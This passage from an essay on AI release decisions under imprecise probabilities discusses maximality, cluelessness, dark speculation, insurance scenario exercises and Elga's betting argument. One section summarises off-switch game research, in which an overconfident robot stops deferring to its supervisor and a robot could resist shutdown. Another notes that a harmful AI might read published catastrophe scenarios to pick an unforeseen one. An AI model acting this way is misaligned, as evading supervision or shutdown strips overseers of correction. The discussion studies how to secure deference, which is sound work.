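The developer can rule out delay if the upper end of the range falls below 3.85%, and releasing now if the lower end rises above 0.25%. The developer should therefore look for evidence that could do either. A study that made 2% seem more plausible than 1%, but excluded neither 0.1% nor 5%, would leave all three options open.

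A long record of safe releases of comparable systems could lower the upper end of the range for *p*. If *p* were 3.85%, the chance of 77 such releases in a row without a catastrophe would be just under 5%, which by a common statistical convention is low enough to reject that value. By the same convention, about 1,200 safe releases would be enough to reject every value above 0.25%, and releasing now would then be the only permitted option. Safe releases could not raise the lower end, because they make low values of *p* more credible. To raise it, the developer would need evidence of danger, such as near misses or a test that revealed a workable route to catastrophe.

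Rejecting a value in this way takes more than conditioning on the evidence. Suppose one distribution gives every release an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. It gave the record of 77 safe releases a probability of about 2%, not zero, so conditioning on that record does not remove it from the set, and it still gives the next release a 5% chance of catastrophe. Philosophers call a related difficulty *belief inertia*. If someone's probability for a hypothesis covers the whole range from 0 to 1, it still does after they learn something ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One proposed remedy is to discard distributions that made the evidence very improbable, but the developer then has to choose the cutoff.

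### Why a small bonus does not break the tie

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options, which means having concluded that they are equally good, from being undecided, which means having reached no such conclusion. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent person will prefer it, but an undecided person may remain undecided.

Suppose a tax credit makes delay worth 1 unit more. Delay is now worth 1 whatever *p* is, but releasing with safeguards is still worth 7.79 if *p* is 0.1% and −2.40 if *p* is 5%. Neither option is better throughout the range, so maximality still permits both. If the developer had been indifferent between them, any bonus for delay would have made it the better option. Here the bonus would have to exceed 7.79 to rule out releasing with safeguards, and 8.99 to rule out releasing now as well. Without the tax credit, a bonus of more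 than 2.40 for releasing with safeguards would rule out delay.

This answers the behaviourist claim that indecision and indifference are the same because they lead to the same choices. It also answers a second complaint in *A note against the maximality rule*, that in interesting cases maximality leaves a person in the same position as a precise Bayesian with even odds. That Bayesian would choose whichever option came with a bonus, however small.

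New evidence, like a small bonus, may not settle a comparison. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni gives the example of someone unsure whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. After weighing many arguments on both sides, she puts the probability that it would between 45% and 65%. One of her reasons for favouring a pause is an open letter with nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rises to 40,000, every distribution in her set moves slightly towards a pause. But the range still includes 50%, so she has no view about which side is more likely to be right.

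### The case against always having a best guess

Precise Bayesians would ask her how much she would bet on the pause reducing the risk. DiGiovanni accepts that she could name a figure if someone forced her to. But her answer would show only that she prefers that exact figure to other exact figures, not that an exact figure describes her belief better than a range does.

He also thinks it is circular to argue that people with exact beliefs make better decisions. Testing this claim requires a measure of how good decisions are. If the measure is expected utility under a particular probability distribution, using it assumes that distribution is the right one. Actual results would be a fairer test, but nobody can observe the results of many different pauses.

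Another suggestion is to assign weights to the distributions in the set and average them. DiGiovanni replies that a person who cannot tell from the evidence how to weigh the original considerations usually cannot tell how to weigh the distributions either. Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because there is more than one way to spread weight evenly. Suppose the developer had reached its range by multiplying the probabilities of two steps, the first between 1% and 10% and the second between 10% and 50%. The product lies between 0.1% and 5%, with a midpoint of 2.55%. Multiplying the midpoints of the two steps instead gives 5.5% × 30%, or 1.65%.

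A person's hunch might still contain information that she cannot put into words. DiGiovanni agrees that she can count the hunch as evidence, but hunches about unfamiliar subjects can also be systematically wrong. If she does not know how to weigh these two facts, the hunch may shift her range of probabilities without narrowing it to a single number. This part of the argument is the most open to challenge, because it depends on how accurate hunches are in a given field, which is partly an empirical question.

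These arguments support the conclusion that a reasonable person can lack a best guess, but they do not establish that anyone's range of probabilities for a particular AI risk should be wide enough to leave her options unranked. DiGiovanni argues for the second claim separately.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Mogensen considers a person who wants to do as much good as possible, counting everyone's welfare equally, now and in the future. She is choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a young child for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. If only the direct effects counted, she should obviously support the bed nets.

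The indirect effects are much harder to judge. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population puts more strain on the environment but may produce more inventions, and either could affect the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, changing the risk by only 1 in 10¹⁶ matters as much as saving one life. Nobody can say whether a donation for bed nets raises or lowers the risk by that much.

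Mogensen concludes that her credal set should include at least one distribution under which Make-A-Wish does more good. Maximality then doesn't require her to prefer the bed nets, though it still permits her to choose them because other distributions favour them. He expects the same result for other charities that improve health in poor countries. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-term future, such as raising awareness of dangers from AI, avoid the problem, because he thinks there is little good evidence that they work.

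He admits that he cannot prove her credal set must be this wide, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous to justify anything narrower. Someone who thinks small effects on extinction risk mostly cancel out would reject that step. The argument applies less to the release decision because its payoffs are fixed. If the developer also had to count every later effect of releasing or delaying, the thresholds of 0.25% and 3.85% would no longer apply.

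DiGiovanni has since extended the case for cluelessness with an argument from unawareness, and in August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of it. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed." The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who defend the view, so the result is better evidence of how firmly they hold it than of whether the critics were right.

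### Paralysis, guidance and boundaries

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. That would follow if a person could act only after finding a best option, but under maximality she may choose any permitted option. Levi accepted that even an ideally rational person sometimes has no best option. A separate problem is that such free choices can lead to losses over a series of decisions.

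The lack of guidance is harder to dismiss. When *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, a developer with a commercial motive could release immediately without violating maximality, even though that would be 40.5 units worse than delay if *p* were 5%. DiGiovanni advises choosing among the permitted options for other reasons, such as moral duties that do not depend on total consequences, or spending more time thinking about how to decide. A duty not to expose others to grave danger might well favour delay, but the decision would then depend very little on the credal set.

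He also replies that how much guidance maximality gives depends on the goal. It works well for avoiding injury, since no plausible probability distribution makes wandering blindly along a road safer than using the pavement. If it offers little help to someone trying to improve the whole future, that may be because the goal is so ambitious. He thinks it is a mistake to adopt narrower beliefs just because they would make decisions easier.

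In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) questions whether maximality is the most plausible rule and explores whether a credal set might show more than where its members agree. One simple way to grade options would be to measure how much of the range favours each. Releasing with safeguards is better than delay over about 76% of the range if the developer measures it in percentage points, and over about 93% on a logarithmic scale. Grading options this way would again require a choice, here of scale, that the evidence does not settle.

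Defaulting to the status quo, as in Bewley's rule, gives guidance but can prevent a person from learning. *The Learning Trap* compares simulated agents that choose freely among incomparable options with agents that fall back on a default. Agents that choose freely learn from acting, so their number of incomparable options shrinks from eleven to one, while the number never shrinks for agents that default. The essay concludes that policies can be comparable even when single acts are not. This is a good reason to run small, reversible experiments, but a much weaker reason to release a system whose first failure might be a catastrophe.

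Critics also question where the range should end, since moving the upper end from 3.8% to 3.9% makes delay permissible again. The maxmin rule has the same threshold, but crossing it matters more there because delay changes from forbidden to required. Under maximality, widening the range can only add permitted options, so a developer that sets its upper end slightly too high still has safeguards available.

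A general principle for setting the ends of a range would be better than judging each case separately. The philosopher Roger White considered requiring a person's range to cover every objective chance her evidence leaves open. Joyce gave a counterexample in which a coin with one black side and one grey side is drawn at random from an urn, where every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The evidence leaves every bias open, but the probability of grey should be exactly 1/2 because the biases are symmetric. Joyce did not offer a precise replacement. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are vague and regards any exact interval as a rough model of belief. In his view, two somewhat arbitrary ends are less arbitrary than a single number, because general principles such as fit with the evidence and simplicity can justify excluding extreme values. A critic can answer that people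 apply these principles by intuition too, and that the same intuition might support a best guess.

### Machines that defer to undecided people

Some researchers also argue for incomplete rankings in the design of AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, a robot can carry out a proposed action, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it must learn from her past choices.

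Suppose the robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 units or −10 to her. Acting then has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing. If she never makes mistakes, deferring to her is worth 5, because she will stop the proposal whenever it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4. But if the robot is certain that the proposal is worth 10, deferring to her with that error rate is worth only 9, so the robot acts without her.

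Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as the robot's other options. If she sometimes does, the robot defers only in some of the cases where it is uncertain about her preferences. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned her preferences from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

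A human with more than one aim may have incomplete preferences. A customer service manager, for example, may care about both cost and fair treatment when one refund policy is cheaper and another is fairer. If the system collecting her preferences forces her to pick one, she may weight the two aims slightly differently each time and so reverse her choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under their model of these shifting weights, her reversals look like mistakes to the robot. A robot with no uncertainty would then avoid her supervision, even though she is rational. If she can instead answer that the policies are incomparable, then again no other option is better than deferring to her on every one of her aims.

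This last result is weaker than the one for a single aim. It guarantees that no other option is better than deferring, but the robot may have no reason to prefer deferring to options that are incomparable with it. The proof also doesn't show that a robot forced to rank every option will always stop deferring, since a robot that is uncertain about its supervisor's preferences may still defer to her when she appears to make mistakes. The theorem shows that incomplete preferences restore a guarantee, but not that they are necessary for deference, so "requires" in the title is too strong for this part of the argument.

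The title's third requirement concerns instructions to shut down. A robot that only assigns a large bonus to obeying could still resist if it had enough valuable tasks left. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no number of completed tasks can outweigh it.

The proofs assume that the human reports her preferences honestly and that the robot knows how often she errs. The model with several aims also assumes that she keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, which resembles Bewley's rule. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world.

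Her preferences are incomplete because she has several utility functions, whereas the developer's are incomplete because it has several probability distributions. The mathematics is similar, since each distribution also gives a separate expected utility for every option. But the robot learns about her incomplete preferences using precise probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues defend this combination, arguing that a precise Bayesian learner can discover that a person's preferences are incomplete. Their theorems therefore support letting people leave options unranked, but they don't show that an AI system should represent its own beliefs with a credal set.

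## Planning when the list of outcomes is incomplete

The distributions in a credal set can differ widely, but they all assign probabilities to the same outcomes. The release decision has two, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and every rule described so far takes that list as given. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for advanced AI, the main difficulty is listing the outcomes. They contrast AI with medicine, where regulators have to find out how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is. With AI, many of the harms worth estimating may be ones that nobody has described yet.

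### What a missing outcome does to a decision

The developer's table gives release with safeguards a payoff of 8 whenever there is no catastrophe, which assumes that nothing else goes badly wrong. Suppose the copies bidding in an electricity market, from the earlier example of unawareness, could cause a long blackout that delay would prevent. Its payoff would be −300 with or without safeguards. A developer that has not thought of the blackout and puts *p* at 1% values release with safeguards at 5.92. If the chance of a blackout is 3%, the actual value is −3.26 and the developer should delay.

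Further study of *p* would not reveal the mistake, and a developer that was cautious about *p* could still make it. For example, a maxmin developer that was sure *p* was no higher than 3% would calculate a lower expectation of 1.76 and release with safeguards. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, omitting an outcome has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero and dividing its real probability among the others. Here the blackout's probability went to "no catastrophe", the outcome with the good payoff. A missing benefit would cause the opposite error, so an incomplete list is not in itself a reason to delay.

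### Adding an outcome to the list

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule for revising probabilities after such a discovery. In their theory, a state of the world specifies the consequence of every available act. If there are two acts, and each can have either of two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead increases it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

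People can also discover a link between things they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about yellow fever, but they did not know that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried it.

Under the central axiom, discovering new states should not change which of two options a person prefers if both give the same results in every new state. She therefore ranks bets on the old states as she did before, so the ratios between those states' probabilities stay the same. If she gives the new outcome probability *n*, she multiplies every old probability by 1 − *n*. This rule is called *reverse Bayesianism* because it adds states and scales down the old probabilities, whereas ordinary conditioning removes states and scales up the rest in proportion.

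The table applies the rule to a developer that put *p* at 1% and has just thought of the blackout.

| Probability given to the blackout | Neither harm | Catastrophe | Value of release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet imagined | 99% | 1% | 5.92 |
| 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 2.86 |
| 3% | 96.03% | 0.97% | −3.26 |
| 10% | 89.1% | 0.9% | −24.67 |

In every row, the harmless outcome is 99 times as likely as the catastrophe. The rule does not determine *n*, but the choice depends on it. The developer should release with safeguards if *n* is below about 1.9% and delay if it is higher. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it does not determine a person's prior probabilities. An observer infers those from the person's choices, and could infer *n* in the same way once the person knows about the new outcome. This is a fair reply from an economist who wants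 to describe behaviour, but it does not help the developer, which needs a value for *n* before it can choose.

The rule also assumes that the person learns nothing else when she makes the discovery. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a person first adds the new possibilities, keeping the old ratios intact, and then conditions on whatever else she has learned. Suppose the developer learned about the blackout from a test in which the copies also evaded their safeguards. The developer should then raise the probability of catastrophe relative to that of a harmless release. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) similarly allow a discovery to rule out states that a person once thought possible.

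The result can also depend on how the developer describes the old outcomes. The developer might count a blackout as one of the ways for there to be no catastrophe, and so take its probability entirely out of the 99%. With *n* at 3% this hardly matters, since the probability of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.97%. But a developer that began with 40% for catastrophe and gave the blackout 20% would still have 40% under this description, compared with 32% if the probabilities of both old outcomes were reduced in proportion. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires reverse Bayesianism. Richard Bradley has defended it, and Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised it.

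### The chance of something new

Nobody can give a probability to the blackout before thinking of it, but a person can give one to "a kind of harm we have not seen before". Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies beliefs of this sort, using formulas that statisticians developed for predicting the discovery of new species. If someone has made *T* observations and found *k* different kinds of thing, her probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

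(*αk* + *θ*) / (*T* + *θ*).

A higher *θ* means she expected more novelty at the start, and a higher *α* means each past surprise does more to raise her expectation of further ones. Suppose the developer has logged 50 incidents of 12 kinds. Setting *θ* = 1 and *α* = 0 gives a rule that dates from 1838, under which the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 1/51, or about 2%. With *α* = 0.5, the chance is 7/51, or about 14%. Schipper shows how to work out both parameters from a person's choices, but the incident log does not determine them.

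The formula assumes that each observation arises in much the same way as the last, which fits a stable product better than a series of increasingly capable AI models. The formula also doesn't measure how bad a new kind of incident would be. Karni and Vierø have since built a model in which a person assigns a utility to consequences she cannot yet describe, but she would have no basis for choosing that number. A developer could still treat a high rate of surprises as a reason to expand access slowly.

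### Inventing catastrophes and pricing them

Carpenter and Ezell, with Pratyush Mallick and Alexandria Westray, propose deliberately reducing the number of catastrophes that no one has imagined. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known, in their phrase, to God alone. Experience moves events out of the last group slowly and with great harm. People who rely on it also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

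Under the proposed procedure, an agency first writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example from *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and then attacks a city's subway. The agency passes the story to a separate group of underwriters, specialists who decide what risks an insurer will cover and at what price. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency adds these figures to estimates for past events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on another story. A useful story includes at least one step where someone could have prevented the disaster, for instance by noticing the terrorist's questions to the AI system.

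The mathematical model is a *jump process*, in which losses drift gradually most of the time but catastrophes cause sudden jumps. If jumps of one type arrive at an average rate of *λ* per year and cause an average loss of *ξ*, the expected loss from them is *λξ* per year. For observed events, an analyst can estimate *λ* by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and *ξ* by averaging the losses. For imagined events, the underwriters have to supply both. Carpenter and colleagues call the sum of the expected losses from all observed and imagined events the *process-knowable risk estimate*, which excludes losses from events that are still unimagined.

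An invented example shows how this estimate compares with one based on history.

| Type of event | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 2 a year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined catastrophe A | once in 50 years | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined catastrophe B | once in 100 years | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined catastrophe C | once in 500 years | $100 billion | $200 million |

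The process-knowable estimate is $600 million a year. An analyst would estimate $100 million from history alone, but the model assumes she also has some chance of thinking of each catastrophe unaided. If that chance is 20%, her estimate averages $200 million, which is $400 million below the process-knowable estimate. She also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. Catastrophe C accounts for a third of the expected loss but more than 80% of the variance, so failing to think of one rare, enormous event can make future losses look far steadier than they are.

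Carpenter and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also show that if other analysts gradually get better at thinking of catastrophes themselves, organised speculation has its largest advantage early on. The agency should continue as long as the next story is worth more than it costs, which could be indefinitely.

The first result is close to true by definition. The proof measures the historical analyst's error against the process-knowable estimate, not the real risk, and leaving positive terms out of a total always makes it smaller. Whether speculation brings an estimate closer to the truth depends on how accurate the underwriters are. The model allows them to misjudge losses but assumes that their errors average out to zero. Suppose the figures in the table are correct, but the underwriters expect catastrophe C once in 50 years. The total rises to $2.4 billion, which is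 $1.8 billion too high, so ignoring the imagined catastrophes would have been more accurate. The paper's claim that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios, is therefore too strong.

Vivid stories could cause this error. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Extra detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. *Dark Speculation* recommends rich detail because it helps underwriters estimate losses,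 but the same detail may distort their estimates of likelihood.

Another difficulty is that a very detailed scenario, such as a car bomb at a named street corner at a stated hour, has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The underwriters must therefore estimate the likelihood of a wider class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class should be. If the classes for two scenarios overlap, adding their expected losses counts some of the losses twice.

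Carpenter and colleagues rely on separating writers from underwriters to control exaggeration. They consider a story so alarming that it pushes the total past the point where a regulator would ban a technology. The procedure can produce a false alarm, especially in the early rounds, if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, but it corrects the exaggeration if the underwriters become more sceptical as stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism in the favourable case and offer no evidence that underwriters have it.

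The paper lists other limits. The basic model treats disasters as independent, but one may set off others. Analysts who have imagined many outcomes may become overconfident about what remains. An AI system with harmful aims might read the published stories and choose something nobody wrote about, so the agency might need to keep some stories private.

### A precedent in terrorism insurance

The United States already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with private insurers. According to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but too few terrorist attacks have occurred for that. In its annual *data call*, the Treasury therefore describes a hypothetical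 attack and requires insurers to calculate what they would have to pay.

The 2025 scenario was set in Newark, New Jersey, and insurers' estimated losses added up to about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack and a cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Estimated losses were about $14.6 billion, mostly from the cyberattack, and the federal government would have had to pay about $4.8 billion before recovering the money through surcharges on policyholders. These figures give the Treasury information that records of past attacks don't contain, such as which kinds of insurer would need federal help.

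*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. The government would write one or more AI catastrophe scenarios each year and require insurers to estimate the losses. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. War games about AI already exist, including some that the research organisation RAND ran on loss of control over AI systems, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that they do not produce systematic estimates of the damage. They think even rough estimates would be useful, because thinking through a disaster leads people to countermeasures.

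They consider the objection that AI catastrophes, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and could set off one another. They answer that many of the damages would be familiar, such as those from a cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001 and now has a working insurance market. This is a good case for trying the exercise on disasters that resemble ones insurers already study, but a much weaker one for trying it on catastrophes that would destroy the insurers too.

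Another reply in *Dark Speculation* does not fit the precedent of the terrorism data call. The paper expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to the least plausible catastrophes, but the data call asks insurers only how much a scenario would cost, not how likely it is. An exact copy for AI would produce a series of large loss estimates with no probabilities attached, which could easily increase alarm. The US Treasury does use commercial software to simulate how often cyberattacks of different sizes might occur, but that is a separate exercise, and the frequencies come from the software's own model. *Dark Speculation* asks underwriters to estimate both the probability and the loss, and the precedent supports only their ability to estimate the loss.

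Insurers would have little evidence for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such cases may help an insurer price the next copyright suit, but they contain almost no information about the chance of a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues value underwriters partly because underwriters make such judgements with their own money at stake. That incentive disappears if insurers decline to cover the risk, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as already withdrawing. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers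 can cover.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Scenario planners in business and the military have often done without probabilities. They write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask how an organisation would cope with each. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, uses a computer to do this for thousands of futures. Analysts simulate each candidate plan under many combinations of uncertain conditions and record where it fails. Failure can mean missing a fixed target or having a large regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for the same future. The analysts then look for a simple description of the conditions that the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

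RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly in futures that combined a drier climate, less water from outside the region and less rain reaching the groundwater. The planners could identify this combination without a probability for each future, and could then look for ways to protect the agency against it.

A small version for the release decision has three uncertain quantities:

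- *p*, from 0.1% to 5%
- the loss in a catastrophe if the developer uses safeguards, from 100 to 400 units instead of a fixed 200
- *q*, the chance that a competitor causes a catastrophe while the developer waits, from 0 to 1%, with a loss of 1,000 units

Suppose a plan fails in any future where its expected value is below −5.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Release now | *p* is above about 1.5% |
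| Release with safeguards | *p* is above about 3.2% and the safeguards are weak (at a *p* of 5%, the loss is above 252) |
| Delay | *q* is above 0.5% |

The developer can now work on the weakness of its most promising plan. Suppose stronger safeguards would halve the loss in a catastrophe but lower the payoff from 8 to 6 if there is no catastrophe. The revised plan's worst expected value is −4.3, so it does not fail in any of the futures tested. The rules in earlier sections would not have produced this plan, because they only rank existing options. The method's greatest strength is probably that it prompts people to design better ones.

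Robust decision making's guarantee covers only the futures in the simulation. The simulation leaves out the blackout, and a 3% chance of it would make the revised plan fail in many of the same futures. Running more combinations of *p*, *q* and the loss would never reveal the blackout, because the computer varies only what the modellers have put in. Modellers therefore need something like dark speculation to supply new outcomes. People using dark speculation could, in turn, use robust decision making to examine what happens to a plan when the underwriters' numbers are wrong.

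Work applying this approach to AI is at an early stage. Its supporters have sketched a simulation in which developers, users and regulators each follow their own rules, and have suggested using it to search for policies that work under many conditions. They give rough outlines for problems such as fairness and existential risk, but no working model or results. A RAND report from October 2025 takes a related approach and explores what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. The water agency could build on established models of rainfall and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how advanced AI will affect society.

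These methods also rely on judgements of likelihood. The Treasury chose an attack on data centres for 2026 rather than a stranger event, presumably because it found such an attack plausible. A modeller who caps *p* at 5% makes the same kind of judgement as someone choosing the ends of a credal set. Choosing the plan that fails in the fewest futures implicitly treats the futures as equally likely. The result then depends on the scale used for *p*, as it did with second-order probabilities. Releasing now fails in about 72% of futures if the developer spaces its values of *p* evenly, but in about 31% if it spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale.

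Defenders of robust decision making can reply that they make fewer judgements of likelihood, and make them later. Before revising its plan, the developer only needs to judge whether *p* could be above 3.2% while the safeguards are weak, rather than form a full distribution over *p*, *q* and the strength of its safeguards. It can direct its tests at that question, which makes its task easier if the tests can answer it. A developer may be able to measure the strength of its safeguards, but whether *p* is above 3.2% is the kind of question on which the forecasters disagree.

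## Whether ambiguity leads to inconsistent choices over time

A developer usually makes several decisions about a system. It may test the system, offer it to a few customers, look at the results and then decide on a wider release. Precise Bayesians argue that when people use a range of probabilities, a series of choices that each look reasonable can lead to a result that nobody would choose.

### Elga's two bets

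The best-known version of this argument comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence seems to support no particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so suppose that a person settles on a range from 10% to 80%. She then receives two offers, one straight after the other:

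- Bet A: she loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it is not.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it is not.

She knows from the start that both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and she learns nothing about the bag in between. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever comes out of the bag, whereas refusing both gets her nothing.

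When the probability of toothpaste is *h*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*h* and Bet B is worth 25*h* − 10. Someone with a single probability takes A if *h* is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. If her probabilities instead range from 10% to 80%, the value of A runs from 12.50 down to −5, and the value of B from −7.50 up to 10. Maximality therefore permits her to refuse each bet, and maxmin requires her to refuse both if she considers each separately.

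Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. Under one rule, the bettor uses the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it can't support that price either. Under another rule, refusing Bet A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, which leads her to take Bet B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, a person who chose a rain poncho over a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

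She could also refuse Bet A while planning to take Bet B, and then keep to the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered Bet B on two occasions, once after refusing Bet A and once on its own. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs from Bet B are the same both times, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to take it on one occasion but not the other. If Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, he finds a rule against breaking them no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to a rule that permits refusing either bet but forbids refusing both.

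The argument depends on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Elga admits that he has no further argument for it. Levi rejected this premise, writing about a similar case that a rational person has no obligation to base both choices on the same probability distribution.

### Looking ahead

The maxmin chooser goes wrong here because she evaluates Bet A as if Bet B were not coming. If she takes Bet A, she will add Bet B, because the two together guarantee a gain of $5, while Bet A alone has a lower expectation of −$5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, whose lower expectation is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. She therefore takes both bets if she thinks one step ahead. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a maxmin chooser with any range takes at least one of the bets if she is sure she will remember her first choice, keep the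 same beliefs and go on following the rule. The first item in Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concerns his earlier statement that a rule of this type often permits refusing both bets.

Chandler also shows that looking ahead does not help someone who uses maximality or E-admissibility. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take Bet B when it is offered. At a probability of 80%, refusing Bet A is worth $5 on average and taking it is worth $0, so both rules permit her to refuse Bet A. When Bet B is offered, they permit her to refuse that too, because it is worth −$7.50 on average at a probability of 10%.

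If she chose a complete plan at the start, both rules would forbid refusing both bets, because taking both is better by $5 under every distribution. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, accuse Elga of conflating a single choice among plans with a series of separate choices. The two are equivalent for a precise Bayesian but not for someone with a range of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

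Elga's point about Sally still has some force against planning. Once she has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the sure $5, and refusing Bet B does no further harm. If she made a mistake, it was refusing Bet A with no intention of taking Bet B. Defenders of planning can answer that precise Bayesians need to keep plans too. For example, a stranded traveller may get a lift only if the driver believes she will pay on arrival, when paying no longer benefits her.

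*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging whole sequences of choices also requires a reliable memory. A precise Bayesian can forget every earlier bet and still avoid a guaranteed loss, as long as her probabilities change only by conditioning on evidence. A person with a range of probabilities may need to remember which bets she has already refused, perhaps for years. If she instead counts her past choices among the things she cares about, she has to answer arguments by the economist Peter Hammond that lead back towards precise Bayesianism.

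Another reply treats the range as vagueness about which single probability a person has. Under every candidate probability, she should take at least one of the bets, so she must take at least one, even if it is indeterminate which. However, no candidate probability supports Ellsberg's preference for known odds. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that it is hard to justify ambiguity aversion over time under rules proposed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, although ambiguity aversion is one reason for using ranges.

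People still use Elga's argument in disputes about the long-term future. In July 2026, a forum post named after his paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, relied on it to dismiss the argument that unawareness makes us clueless, which requires imprecise probabilities. Anyone who uses it this way also has to accept Elga's undefended premise and explain why looking ahead or planning would not be enough.

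### A plan abandoned at the urn

In Elga's example, the person learns nothing between her choices. New information creates a separate problem. *Dynamic consistency* requires that an agent still want to carry out its earlier plan after learning something. A maxmin chooser can violate this requirement, as Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones shows.

Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball drawn is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is blue or yellow. Before she makes her final choice, someone draws the ball and tells her whether it is yellow.

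| What she knows | Lowest chance for "red or yellow" | Lowest chance for "blue or yellow" | Maxmin choice |
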